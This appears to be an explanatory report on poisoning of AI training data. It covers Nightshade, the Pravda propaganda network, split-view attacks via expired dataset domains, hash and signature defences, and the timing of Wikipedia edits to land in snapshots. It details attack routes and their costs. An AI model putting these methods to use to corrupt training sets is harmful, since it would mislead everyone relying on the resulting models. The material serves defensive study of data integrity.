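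Nightshade is a tool for artists who don't want AI companies to train on their pictures. It alters an image in ways that people can't see but that teach an image model the wrong meaning for a word. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reports that fewer than 100 altered images could control what Stable Diffusion XL, a popular open image model, drew for a chosen word. With 50 images, the model was very likely to draw a cow when asked for a car. About 250 attacks on different words left it unable to produce meaningful images.

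The researchers say this is because even common words describe only a small part of an image dataset. The word "dog", for example, accounts for about 0.1% of training images. But in LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million images that they examined, that would be 600,000 pictures. The correctly labelled dogs among them would counteract the poison, so 100 altered images may not be enough when a developer trains on a collection of that size.

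Shan and colleagues found that Nightshade resisted the defences they tried, but other researchers have since built tools to undo its alterations. One of these, LightShed (USENIX Security 2025), learns to recognise the altered images and remove the changes, so that a developer could train on the artist's work. If a developer only detected the images and discarded them, the work would stay out of training, as the artists wanted.

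Nightshade is clearly meant to poison training data, and some images altered with it have very likely ended up in training sets, since artists post them online where anyone can collect them. But the published evidence that it changes models comes from experiments, not from a commercial model trained on altered images collected from the web.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* reports that the network has about 150 sites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, suggested that the network's real audience was AI models and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

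The evidence that the network aims to influence language models is circumstantial. In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the digital forensics lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, considers this aim almost certain. The lab points out that the English-language site gives crawlers a directory of its pages, which makes the site easy to copy. But ordinary news sites also do this so that search engines can find them.

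Much of the alarm about the network came from an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously* reports that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33.55% of answers, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no real answer in 18.22%. Many people took this as evidence of poisoned training data. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) makes that claim in its headline, but the article quotes NewsGuard as referring to the chatbots' "retrieved data", meaning what they find by searching.

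Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, found much lower figures. In April 2025 they put 13 questions based on Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked each question four times from each of two countries, collecting 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Most of the answers that cited Pravda treated the claim as unverified or disputed.

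Nearly all the citations came in response to very specific questions that closely matched stories on Pravda sites. The researchers conclude that the chatbots used what they could find on subjects where reliable sources have published little or nothing, known as data voids. They also criticise NewsGuard for relying on obscure questions and not publishing its full list of prompts.

The data-void explanation is convincing for most of these answers, but it doesn't rule out manipulation. Someone who wanted to influence chatbots would have good reason to fill the gaps that reputable outlets leave, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that people may create data voids deliberately. They describe their study as preliminary. They used only English prompts on a single day. Because the chatbots could search the web, the study also reveals little about what the models had learned in training.

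DFRLab searched Common Crawl for the network's English-language pages to find out what might reach a training set. It found 37 in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Those pages are still a tiny part of the archive, which developers filter before training.

DFRLab couldn't test whether these pages had changed a model. The largest suitable model it had, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on data that ended in December 2023, before most of the pages existed. Instead, the lab gave the model the openings of older articles to see whether it would continue them from memory. The model reproduced a 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, almost word for word. The article, which spread a false story about biological laboratories in Ukraine, had at least 17 copies in Common Crawl.

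The same test failed for Doppelgänger, another Russian influence campaign, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. Being in the archive therefore doesn't guarantee that a site's content gets into a model. For the sites of Glassbridge, a Chinese network, Common Crawl saved mostly empty pages, because the articles were loaded by scripts that its crawler doesn't run.

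The RT result shows that a model can absorb state propaganda in training, but not that RT wrote the article for AI models or that a finished chatbot would present the story as true. DFRLab predicts that the Pravda pages will almost certainly skew future models, citing the 250-document result. But that result involved a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, which is a poor guide to how a model will describe the war in Ukraine.

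Some developers already filter out the network. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers excluded websites under EU sanctions, including Pravda domains. Blocking domains will miss some Pravda content, because the network keeps adding domains and its claims also appear on other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles that cite Pravda pages, and most developers would not want to block Wikipedia.

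### How strong the evidence is

| Case | Did someone aim it at AI models? | Did it reach a training set? | Did it change a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam addresses in code | No evidence of this | Very likely | Yes, models repeat the addresses |
| Fake GitHub projects | Netcraft alleges it | Plausible but unproven | Possibly, in the $2,500 case |
| Poison Fountain | Yes, openly | Unknown | No evidence |
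| Nightshade | Yes, openly | Very likely | Only in experiments |
| Pravda network | Several groups allege it | In Common Crawl, but training use unproven | Untested |

The case with the strongest evidence that a model changed shows no sign of intent. Evidence of an effect is weakest for the campaigns that were most clearly deliberate. This is partly because of how people find these cases. Protesters want attention and propaganda networks publish in bulk, so both are easy to notice. Someone who planted a backdoor would want to keep it secret, and ordinary tests would probably miss it. The lack of a proven case is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has succeeded.

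### The argument over poisoning as protest

People who poison data in protest have different aims. Poison Fountain's organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity. They believe regulation alone can't contain a technology that has already spread around the world, so they see weapons as the only option left. Artists usually have a narrower complaint. They can ask crawlers to stay away, but as Shan and colleagues point out, they can't enforce the request or check whether a company has respected it. Nightshade is meant to make ignoring these requests costly. Thomson, a researcher in visual communication and digital media, defends this kind of poisoning as a response to a violation of artists' moral rights.

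The broadest defence of data poisoning comes from researchers at Monash University in Australia, whose essay Stuff republished as *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form* (2026). They compare poisoning to sabotage by workers in past labour disputes. They argue that it may be justified civil disobedience if governments allow AI companies to violate people's rights to privacy, copyright or secure work, but warn that it may be a crime under US or UK computer misuse laws. The essay cites the philosopher John Rawls, but his account of civil disobedience requires people to act openly, so it fits a public campaign better than secret tampering.

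A protest can also be hard to tell from a joke. The Reddit group behind the false story that Donald Trump had died of rabies has 46,000 followers, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Reddit told the magazine that it had taken no action because the group is clearly satire. A human reader would probably agree, but a crawler copies the posts without the context that shows they are satire.

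Critics doubt that poisoning helps the people it is supposed to protect. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, a post on a Polish digital humanities blog, argues that poisoning hardly counts as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made content online. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* objects that chatbots already make too many mistakes and that more false information would harm everyone who relies on them. The Monash researchers partly agree, because many people trust chatbots even when the answers are wrong.

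The damage may also fall on developers the attacker didn't intend to harm. TechRadar notes that large AI companies filter their data heavily, while specialised systems in hospitals or banks often learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks. DFRLab similarly says that small developers and open-model projects depend more on public crawls and are less likely to filter them rigorously. A protester who posts buggy code to hurt the largest AI companies could easily do more harm to a university or volunteer project that lacks the resources to remove it.

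## How can users check that they download the data the curators saw?

Users can check each file against a hash that the curator published. For index datasets, this detects any content that was swapped after the curator collected it. But an exact check discards a lot of harmless data, and the most popular download tool leaves it off by default.

### Split-view poisoning

Carlini and colleagues named this weakness split-view poisoning, because the curator and the user can see different things at the same address. An attacker can exploit it without breaking into anything, because website owners rent their domain names. When an owner stops paying, anyone can rent the name and control every image address under it.

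The researchers checked the domains in ten image datasets in 2022 and later reported figures for three more. Every dataset had some content on expired domains. The share is generally higher in older datasets, whose domain registrations have had more time to lapse.

| Dataset | Released | Content on expired domains | Hashes of the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | Yes, from version 1.2 |
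| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | Yes |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | No |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 1.04% | Added after the researchers' warning |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | Added after the warning |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | Added after the warning |
| LAION-5B (three parts) | 2022 | 0.29% to 0.55% | Added after the warning |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | Similarity hash only |
| MMC4-FF, RefinedWeb, OBELISC | 2023 | 0.09% to 0.24% | No |

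Even a new dataset can be vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that anyone could have bought for less than $1,000 in total.

At 2023 prices, control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 images, would have cost about $60 a year. To test whether such a small share could matter, researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model that matches pictures with captions. The model misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of tests. A second experiment, which aimed to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as obscene, succeeded more than 90% of the time. The domains hosting the replaced images would have cost up to $1,000, so these experiments don't show that an attack would succeed for $60.

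People still download these old lists. The researchers bought six expired domains from each of the ten datasets, returned only error messages, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker who owned those domains could have poisoned.

Text corpora are less exposed, because curators usually publish the text itself. Split-view poisoning is mainly a problem for images, audio and video.

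### How the hash check works

The curator computes the hash H(x) of each file x when first collecting it and publishes the hash next to the file's address. When a user later downloads a file x′ from that address, the download tool keeps it only if H(x′) equals H(x). H should be a strong function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash.

The hashes take up little space. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so a list of 5.5 billion images would need about 177 gigabytes of hashes, compared with several hundred terabytes for the images.

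The curator has to hash the image file itself. LAION-5B originally came with hashes of each image's address and caption, which stay the same when someone replaces the image. Users also have to compare hashes before they resize or convert an image, since either step changes the file.

Published hashes protect users only if someone checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub, two collections of celebrity faces, came with hashes, but Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each and found only one per dataset that offered a check. For PubFig, users had to run the check as a separate step.

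The researchers warned the curators of all ten datasets. Six of the lists now include image hashes: Conceptual Captions, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests they logged.

That check is optional, so anyone who runs *img2dataset* with its standard settings gets no protection from the published hashes. The tool's PyPI page recommends the check to users who want "to be extra safe" and warns that some of the images the check drops are still good. It isn't known how many users turn it on.

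Sources differ on which hash LAION, the nonprofit behind the LAION datasets, provides. Carlini and colleagues report SHA-256, but *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* (LAION, 2024) describes MD5 hashes, and the instructions for img2dataset also use MD5. LAION-5B users therefore probably get MD5, an older and weaker function.

*Trainwreck* (2023), a study of attacks on image classifiers, warns that it may be easy to alter a poisoned file until its MD5 hash matches the original's. This probably overstates the danger. MD5's known flaw is that one person can create two files with the same hash. Matching the hash of a file somebody else made is much harder, so MD5 should still let users detect images replaced by someone who buys a domain after the curator has hashed its images. But a curator starting today has no good reason to choose MD5 over SHA-256.

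### What newer datasets do

CommonPool, a 2023 list of 12.8 billion images, includes a hash for each image, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025). DataComp, the project that published CommonPool, provides a script that downloads the images with img2dataset, a tool that can check them against the hashes.

Some users build weaker checks of their own. *Theia* (2026) describes a project that downloaded images from Incidents1M, a list of pictures of disasters and accidents. Its download program rejects incomplete files and error pages saved as images, and when a link is dead, it tries another from the list. These tests are good at catching broken files, but a planted picture would probably pass them because it is a valid image.

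*LAION-BVD* (Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues, 2026) describes LAION's newest list, which contains 1.3 billion addresses of videos on YouTube, Vimeo and Dailymotion. The curators tried to download 130 million of the videos and succeeded with about 60%. They never saw the videos in the other nine tenths of the list, so they could not hash them. LAION's *Dataset Versions*, which describes the available downloads, mentions addresses and other metadata for the lists but no hashes.

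The danger is smaller here than with ordinary websites because 97% of the downloaded videos come from YouTube. Nobody can take over a YouTube address by buying an expired domain, and YouTube doesn't let uploaders put a new file at an old address.

LAION also offers part of this collection as files, including 55 million video clips and 300 million still frames. Everyone who downloads these gets the curators' copies, which removes the split view. Carlini and colleagues call this the simplest defence, but consider it unrealistic for most large datasets, for the same reasons that curators publish lists of URLs instead of files.

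Curators can also share a dataset over a file-sharing network that uses the data's hash as its address. *ScatSpotter* (2024), a dataset for detecting dog poop in photographs, is available this way. Changing the data changes its hash, so the old address can't lead to the altered version.

### The cost of demanding an exact match

An exact hash check can reject most of the images still available in a dataset. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions with what they downloaded from the same addresses in 2023. Of the 3.3 million original images, 0.4 million were no longer online, and 1.8 million of the remaining 2.9 million no longer matched their original hashes. The check would therefore drop 62% of the available images and leave the user with 1.1 million, a third of the original dataset.

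Most of the 1.8 million changes were probably harmless. Websites often recompress images, crop them or upload sharper versions, and any of these changes the hash. The researchers' earlier search for attacks on this dataset also found nothing malicious. So nearly all the dropped images are likely false positives, and a user who loses most of a dataset this way will be tempted to turn off the check.

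The US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand published *AI Data Security* (2025), which recommends that curators regularly download the items on their own lists again and remove or review anything that has changed. Curators could then publish new hashes for changed pictures that are still fine. This is practical for a small dataset, but almost half of LAION-400M's images changed within nine months of its release, far too many for people to review.

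Users discard less data if they check images with a similarity hash, also called a perceptual hash, than with a hash of the exact file. A perceptual hash summarises what a picture looks like, for example its broad pattern of light and dark areas. A resized copy gets the same or nearly the same value as the original, so the user can keep it. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes.

A similarity hash improves on an exact one only because it gives many different files the same value, which lets an attacker adjust a poisoned picture until its value matches the original's. Researchers have repeatedly fooled such hashes, and Carlini and colleagues conclude that the hashes wouldn't meaningfully prevent poisoning. They can still catch crude replacements. A similarity comparison revealed the one Conceptual Captions domain whose new owner served advertisements in place of the pictures.

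Users could also lose less data by dropping a changed image only if its domain has changed hands. Carlini and colleagues used this rule to search for attacks, and it flagged so few domains that it would keep almost all of the 1.8 million changed images. However, it would miss hacked websites and owners who swap their own pictures, and it depends on registration records, which were misleading for two of the flagged domains. The rule looks like a promising compromise, but Carlini and colleagues did not test it as a defence.

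### Signatures and public logs

Hashes protect users only if the list of hashes is genuine. An attacker who broke into the curator's account could replace both an address and its hash, and their file would then pass the check.

The curator digitally signs the list with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that list. Because the list contains a hash of every item, one signature covers the whole dataset.

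Many people use only part of a large dataset, and they shouldn't need the full list to check a few images. A Merkle tree, which *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) recommends for training data, removes that need. The curator builds it by hashing the items' hashes in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs until a single hash represents the entire dataset. The curator then signs that final hash. To check one item among n, a user needs only about log₂(n) other hashes, which is 33 for a dataset of 5.5 billion images.

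Keeping a secret key safe for years is difficult, especially for volunteers. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, avoids the need for one by tying each signature to an account the signer already has, such as an email account. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has adapted this kind of signing for AI. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common format. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that NVIDIA has built it into NGC and Google has built it into Kaggle, their sites for sharing models.

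Dataset signing is further behind. Google (2025) and Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* both described it as a future goal. A few months later, the SciPy conference talk *From Model to Trust* (2025) presented an extension of the method to datasets. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), still the latest release in May 2026, is labeled "alpha", meaning an early version.

Curators could sign a list of addresses and hashes with existing technology, but no major index dataset appears to include a signed list. The NSA guidance goes further than current practice, recommending that curators sign the original data, that anyone who later changes the data sign the change, and that developers stop a training run if the data fails its check.

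A valid signature doesn't prove that everyone received the same dataset. A dishonest curator, or an intruder who stole the key, could sign a clean list for most users and a poisoned one for a single company.

A public append-only log would make a poisoned version much harder to hide. Anyone can read the log, and its operator can add entries but can't secretly change or delete old ones. Web browsers already use such logs to expose fraudulent website certificates, and Carlini and colleagues propose the same approach for datasets. The curator would record each version's hash in the log, and download tools would refuse any version that wasn't there. An attacker would have to record the poisoned version in public, where the real curator could notice it.

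This only works if someone watches the log. Curators must also be able to withdraw material, as LAION did when it found links to illegal images. A log that stored every address would keep those links public forever, so recording only a hash of the whole list is safer.

For datasets, such logs are still only a proposal. In a 2026 draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Sharif suggests a chain of signed records running from a model's training data to its answers. The draft has not been adopted as a standard.

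### A matching hash doesn't mean clean data

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* lists protection against dataset poisoning among the benefits of signing, but signing protects only against changes made after the data is signed. Like hashes, signatures and logs cannot show that the curator's file was harmless.

In December 2023, for example, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained 1,008 links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. LAION had computed hashes for the dataset's images nine months earlier, so the suspected images would have passed a hash check.

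The hashes did help with the clean-up. Child-protection organisations and researchers provided hashes of known abuse images, and LAION compared them with the hashes in its dataset. In August 2024 it released a new version without the 2,236 links that matched. Nobody had to open the links to find the matches. But this method works only for images that someone has already identified, and defenders have no comparable list of poisoned training images.

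The date of the hash matters too. Carlini and colleagues note that the original image files of LAION-400M no longer existed when they studied it, so the hashes now distributed with it presumably come from a later download. If someone had replaced an image before that download, its hash would match the replacement. The researchers found no sign of such attacks there, so the delay probably did little harm, but curators can avoid the problem by hashing each file when they first collect it.

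The NSA guidance points out that web crawls have no curated original to hash. A user can confirm that a Common Crawl file matches the published one, but nobody has reviewed the pages inside it. Wikipedia does have reviewers, but if the export program copies an article before they reach a bad edit, the download will contain that edit and still pass a hash check.

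## Do volunteer editors catch malicious changes before a snapshot is taken?

Volunteers remove most blatant vandalism from Wikipedia within minutes, so only a little of it is likely to reach a snapshot. They take much longer to catch malicious changes that look reasonable, and they never notice some of them. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, could keep out more bad edits by waiting a day before it publishes a snapshot, but nothing in its public documents suggests that it does.

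### How Wikipedia reviews edits

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia pages, even without an account, and edits go live immediately, before anyone reviews them. Volunteers called patrollers watch a feed of recent changes for vandalism and revert it, which means restoring an earlier version of the page. *HelloFresh* (2024), a test of how well language models judge Wikipedia edits, counts about 7 million edits in January 2024, of which editors reverted about 300,000, or 4%.

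Administrators can let only established accounts edit a page that attracts a lot of vandalism. A milder measure, called pending changes, lets anyone edit, but most readers don't see a newcomer's edit until an experienced editor approves it. The German Wikipedia reviews almost all its articles this way, while the English one reviews only a small number. This review protects a training set only if the developer uses the approved version of the page rather than the latest one.

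Volunteers on nine Wikipedias have built bots to help revert vandalism, according to *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator*, a 2026 discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, the Wikimedia Foundation's public project tracker. These bots depend on their maintainers. Participants noticed that the Bulgarian bot had not run since August 2025 and that the Portuguese one seemed to have stopped in 2020. The Foundation now offers its own program, Automoderator, which has replaced the volunteers' bot on the Spanish Wikipedia.

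### How long bad edits last

Published revert times range from seconds to years, largely because researchers have counted different things. Carlini and colleagues studied the English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 and identified reverts by phrases that editors and their tools often leave in edit comments. *Essential work* (XiaoXiao-WMF, 2024), a Wikimedia Foundation research log, includes an analysis of 142,538 edits to articles connected with the 2024 US elections. *spike_T426469_revert_window.md* (xcollazo, 2026) has the broadest count, covering 467 million reverted edits from all Wikimedia projects and all years.

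| Reverted edits | How long they lasted |
|---|---|
| English Wikipedia, 2021–22 | About half were gone in 5 minutes, 68% in an hour, 90% in a day |
| US election articles, 2024 | Half were gone in 92 minutes, three quarters in 20 hours |
| US election articles, only edits that a model scored as high-risk | Half were gone in 2 minutes, three quarters in 17 minutes |
| All Wikimedia projects, all years | 55% were gone in 2 days, 70% in 30 days, 87% in a year |

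The last row makes vandalism look more durable than it is. It counts every edit undone by restoring a page's exact earlier text, including edits in content disputes and routine changes by bots. It also covers Wikimedia's dictionaries, and in several small ones more than 99% of reverts came in a later month than the edit. The first row probably makes vandalism look less durable than it is, because reverts with standard comments often come from fast tools.

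The Foundation's working definition of a vandalism revert, in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Baseline*, counts only reverts made within 24 hours. This is a sensible way to separate vandalism from disputes, but statistics based on it can't measure how much vandalism lasts longer than a day.

Slow reverts matter most for training data. About 35% of the reverts that xcollazo counted came in a later calendar month than the edit, so those edits were live when the month ended and could have entered a monthly snapshot even if nobody had timed them to do so.

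In the election data, editors reverted 13,523 of the edits, but a model scored only 578 of these, about 4%, as high-risk. Another 175 high-risk edits stayed in place, and it is unclear from the log whether editors missed them or the model was wrong. None of the figures in the table include bad edits that nobody has reverted yet.

### Models that score edits

The high-risk scores come from a revert-risk model, which estimates the probability that editors will revert an edit. Wikimedia Foundation's *Moderator Tools/Automoderator* describes two versions, one that supports 47 languages and one that does not depend on language. Patrollers can use the scores to decide which edits to check first, and Automoderator reverts any edit that scores above a threshold that each Wikipedia's community chooses.

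The scores help much more in some languages than in others. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request*, the Foundation tested a revert-risk model on edits made from August 2024 onwards. For each language, analysts set the threshold so that the model flagged about 15% of unreverted edits, then counted how many of the reverted edits it caught.

| Wikipedia | Share of reverted edits the model flagged | Unreverted edits flagged for each reverted one |
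|---|---|---|
| Lithuanian | 97% | 3 |
| German | 80% | 4 |
| Urdu | 80% | 103 |
| Japanese | 56% | 10 |
| Malay | 30% | 6 |

The number of editors doesn't explain these differences, since the model did far better on Lithuanian Wikipedia than on the much larger Japanese one. The Urdu result shows how false positives can outnumber correct flags when a filter looks for something rare. Urdu editors revert only about 0.2% of edits, so a patroller would have to check around a hundred flagged edits to find one that others had reverted.

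This kind of test is also circular. If Malay editors overlook a bad edit, the test treats that edit as good and counts flagging it as an error. A model that learns from past reverts may therefore learn to miss the same kinds of bad edits that the editors missed.

One way around this is to have an expert judge the edits afresh. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for detecting vandalism on Wikidata, the database of facts behind Wikipedia and many other services. Vandalism there can spread to those services. In 2017, after someone altered the entry for Bulgaria, iPhones gave the pop song "Despacito" as the country's national anthem.

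The researchers asked an experienced editor to label 1,000 Wikidata edits and left out those the editor was unsure about. Their model performed about as well on the remaining 755 as it had on the revert records, which suggests the records are a reasonable guide for ordinary vandalism. With this model, patrollers would have to check 29% of edits to find 99% of the vandalism, compared with 55% using the older system. That nearly halves the work, but it is still a lot to check on a site that receives about ten edits a second.

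Automatic reverts need a stricter threshold than lists of edits for patrollers to review, because nobody checks the edit first. The Foundation had estimated from the Indonesian Wikipedia that reverting only edits with a score of at least 0.87 would give an error rate of about 1%. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, staff then applied this threshold to 4,508 edits from one week in January 2026 on the Simple English Wikipedia. Automoderator would have reverted about 580 of them, more than the 509 that people and bots reverted in total. The product team concluded that the threshold probably didn't suit that wiki.

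The volunteers' bots also make mistakes. On the Simple English Wikipedia, other editors undid 6.2% of the local bot's reverts, and on the Romanian Wikipedia they undid 1.7%. Wrongly reverting newcomers also discourages people who might have become patrollers.

### Frontrunning

A snapshot keeps a bad edit even if volunteers revert it soon afterwards. Carlini and colleagues call deliberately timing an edit to exploit this frontrunning. Vandals who edit at random times rarely get their changes into a snapshot, since most of their edits don't last. Someone who could estimate when the snapshot program would reach an article would have much better odds.

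The researchers combined Wikipedia's snapshot records with its revert times to estimate how often a well-timed edit would still be live when a snapshot captured the article. They estimated that 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles could be poisoned this way in 2022. Of the 35 other languages they analyzed, 22 were easier to poison than English, and the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. This is a particular problem for multilingual models, which tend to rely more on Wikipedia because many languages have less other text.

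The 6.5% figure makes more sense as the chance that one malicious edit to a typical Wikipedia article would have got into the snapshot than as the share of Wikipedia an attacker could poison. It may even be too low, because the researchers made cautious assumptions about timing and allowed only one attempt per article. Nobody has poisoned 6.5% of Wikipedia, and the researchers, who made no edits themselves, did not expect that anyone could. They chose the most favourable timing with hindsight. Wikipedia also limits how quickly people can edit and blocks addresses that vandals use, so an attempt to alter hundreds of thousands of articles in a day would fail early.

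### Randomising and waiting

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences to Wikimedia, whose researchers had acknowledged the weakness. One is to copy the articles in random order over a long enough period. If the program copies each article at a random moment within 24 hours, and volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to remove a bad edit, then an edit made at the start of the period has a 2.5/24, or about 10%, chance of being copied. The defence would therefore protect about 90% of articles. It would add little time, because copying the English Wikipedia already took nearly a day in 2022.

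The average of 2.5 hours is far above the typical 5 minutes because a minority of bad edits last for hours or days. Randomising the snapshot helps less where slow reverts are more common. On the US election articles, a quarter of the reverted edits lasted between 7 and 92 minutes, a quarter between 92 minutes and 19.6 hours, and a quarter longer than that. Even if each of these edits lasted only the minimum for its group, and the fastest quarter were reverted instantly, the edits would have been live for an average of 5.3 of the first 24 hours. A randomised snapshot would then have protected at most 78% of the articles. However, many of those edits were probably political disagreements rather than vandalism.

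The other defence is a waiting period. Wikimedia would copy each article, hold the copy for a day, apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime, and then publish it. In the 2021–22 data, editors reverted about 50% of bad edits within 5 minutes and 90% within a day. Waiting a day would cut the share of bad edits left in the snapshot from half to a tenth. The corrections must come from trusted editors, because otherwise an attacker could use the waiting period to delete good text from the copy.

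A day's delay hardly matters for a file that comes out once a month. Longer waits bring smaller gains. Across all Wikimedia projects, extending the wait from two days to a week would catch another 7% of reverted edits, and extending it to 30 days another 8%.

Both defences assume that a bad edit stays out once someone has reverted it. They offer less protection if an attacker uses fake accounts to restore it. They also do nothing about edits that nobody reverts, and neither calculation includes them.

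Developers can use the edit history to create their own waiting period, even if Wikimedia doesn't act. *WPTokens* (2026), a dataset for studying how Wikipedia's editors regulate one another, does something close to this with the French Wikipedia. Its program compares the hash of each revision with those of the 15 revisions before it. If it matches one of them, an editor has restored an earlier version, and the program leaves out everything in between. Vandalism that editors reverted therefore does not appear in the dataset's record of added and deleted text.

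A developer could take each article as it stood a week before the end of the history, and go back further wherever editors reverted that version during the week. This requires the full history, which is far larger than the current articles. It would also miss corrections where an editor removes a false sentence and improves something else at the same time, because the new version's hash won't match that of any earlier version.

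### The exports since January 2026

Wikimedia has changed how it produces snapshots since Carlini and colleagues studied them. The Foundation made the decision on 12 January, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). A new set of files, called MediaWiki Content File Exports, now appears alongside the old ones, and exports come out once a month instead of twice. The Foundation has also deprecated the older files that contain the full edit history and those that contain the current text of every page, including discussion pages.

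The new files come from a different system. They draw on the Foundation's internal data tables, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, and the aim is to guarantee a reliable service and retire the old process. One of these tables holds the latest revision of every page. The Foundation updates it daily and uses it as an intermediate step for the exports, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*.

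It is unclear from the public record whether this closes the frontrunning gap. The project pages discuss reliability, file formats and computing costs, but not vandalism, random ordering, a waiting period or how long an edit must survive before it enters an export. Moving to one export a month halves the number of snapshots an attacker could target, but each one stays the latest version for twice as long.

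Even if the new system filters out short-lived edits, many users would not benefit, because training sets have traditionally started from a file that the old system still produces. This file contains just the current articles and a few related pages, and the Foundation's engineers told users in 2026 that they had no plan to remove it. Until the Foundation publishes more detail, developers should assume that exports from either system can contain edits that no one had time to check.

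The new tables could make a waiting period easier to introduce. The Foundation already records which edits were reverted and how long that took, so it has most of the information it would need.

### Signals for developers

Companies that reuse a lot of Wikipedia can get more information about each edit from Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's commercial data service. Its *Data Model and Data Dictionary* lists "credibility signals". Some describe the article, such as whether it is protected and how many people watch it. Others describe the latest edit, including its revert-risk score and whether it belongs to a version that reviewers have approved. The service also supplies the age of the editor's account and the editor's edit count. A free account gives access to monthly snapshots.

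Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* suggests that a customer who sees a risky edit can keep the old version of the article and wait for the next one. This delays only suspicious edits. Another signal marks articles less than 90 days old that no patroller has reviewed, and a cautious developer could leave these out. A third marks articles about breaking news, where the text changes quickly and early versions are often wrong.

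Wikimedia Enterprise leaves all decisions to the customer and stresses that its signals are not filters or judgements about good and bad edits. Developers therefore have to choose a threshold, and the tests in Malay and Urdu suggest that a single threshold for all languages would work badly.

A developer could also misread the data. The service omits empty fields, so a missing score doesn't mean a low risk. For Wikidata, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Integrate revertrisk to wikidata [1 week]* specifies that an update should go out even if the scoring system fails to respond. The score also covers only the latest edit. If a bot repairs a link in an article that someone has just vandalised, the low score applies to the bot's edit, but the vandalism is still in the text. Checking the scores of all recent edits to the article is safer.

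It isn't publicly known how many AI developers use these signals to reject edits, or how much poison such a filter would stop.

### Volunteer-made datasets

Some projects review contributions before publishing them, which leaves no gap between publication and review to exploit. Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recorded speech, is one of the simplest examples. Volunteers read sentences aloud, and others listen and vote on whether each recording matches its sentence. A recording counts as valid once it has at least two votes in favour and more for than against. Two people are often enough because the question is narrow and most speakers of the language can answer it.

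OpenAssistant asked its volunteers for harder judgements. More than 13,500 people wrote 161,443 messages, gave 461,292 quality ratings (nearly three per message), and ranked alternative answers to the same question. The published data includes the ratings, so a developer can apply a stricter quality standard than the project did. But a volunteer who finds an answer polite, clear and plausible may still not know whether it is true.

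About 3,000 people from 119 countries contributed roughly 204,000 prompts and answers in 65 languages to Aya, a dataset organised by the research lab of the AI company Cohere. Reviewers could rewrite poor examples as well as rate them. Rewriting is a good way to improve honest work, but it gives the reviewer as much influence over the text as the author has, so a project has to check the rewritten version too.

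All three approaches depend on the reviewers being different people. Suppose sham accounts cast 10% of the votes and the project assigns items to reviewers at random. The chance that the first two votes on an item both come from sham accounts is then 0.1², or 1%. In a language with few volunteers, one person with several accounts might cast half the votes, which raises the chance to 25%. Random assignment is still much better than letting reviewers choose their items, because sham accounts that can choose could all approve the same ones. Projects can also limit each account's share of the votes and require more votes per item in languages with few reviewers.

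These projects designed their reviews mainly to catch careless or low-quality work. No published test seems to measure how well the reviews would catch someone deliberately trying to pass them.

### Changes that reviewers accept

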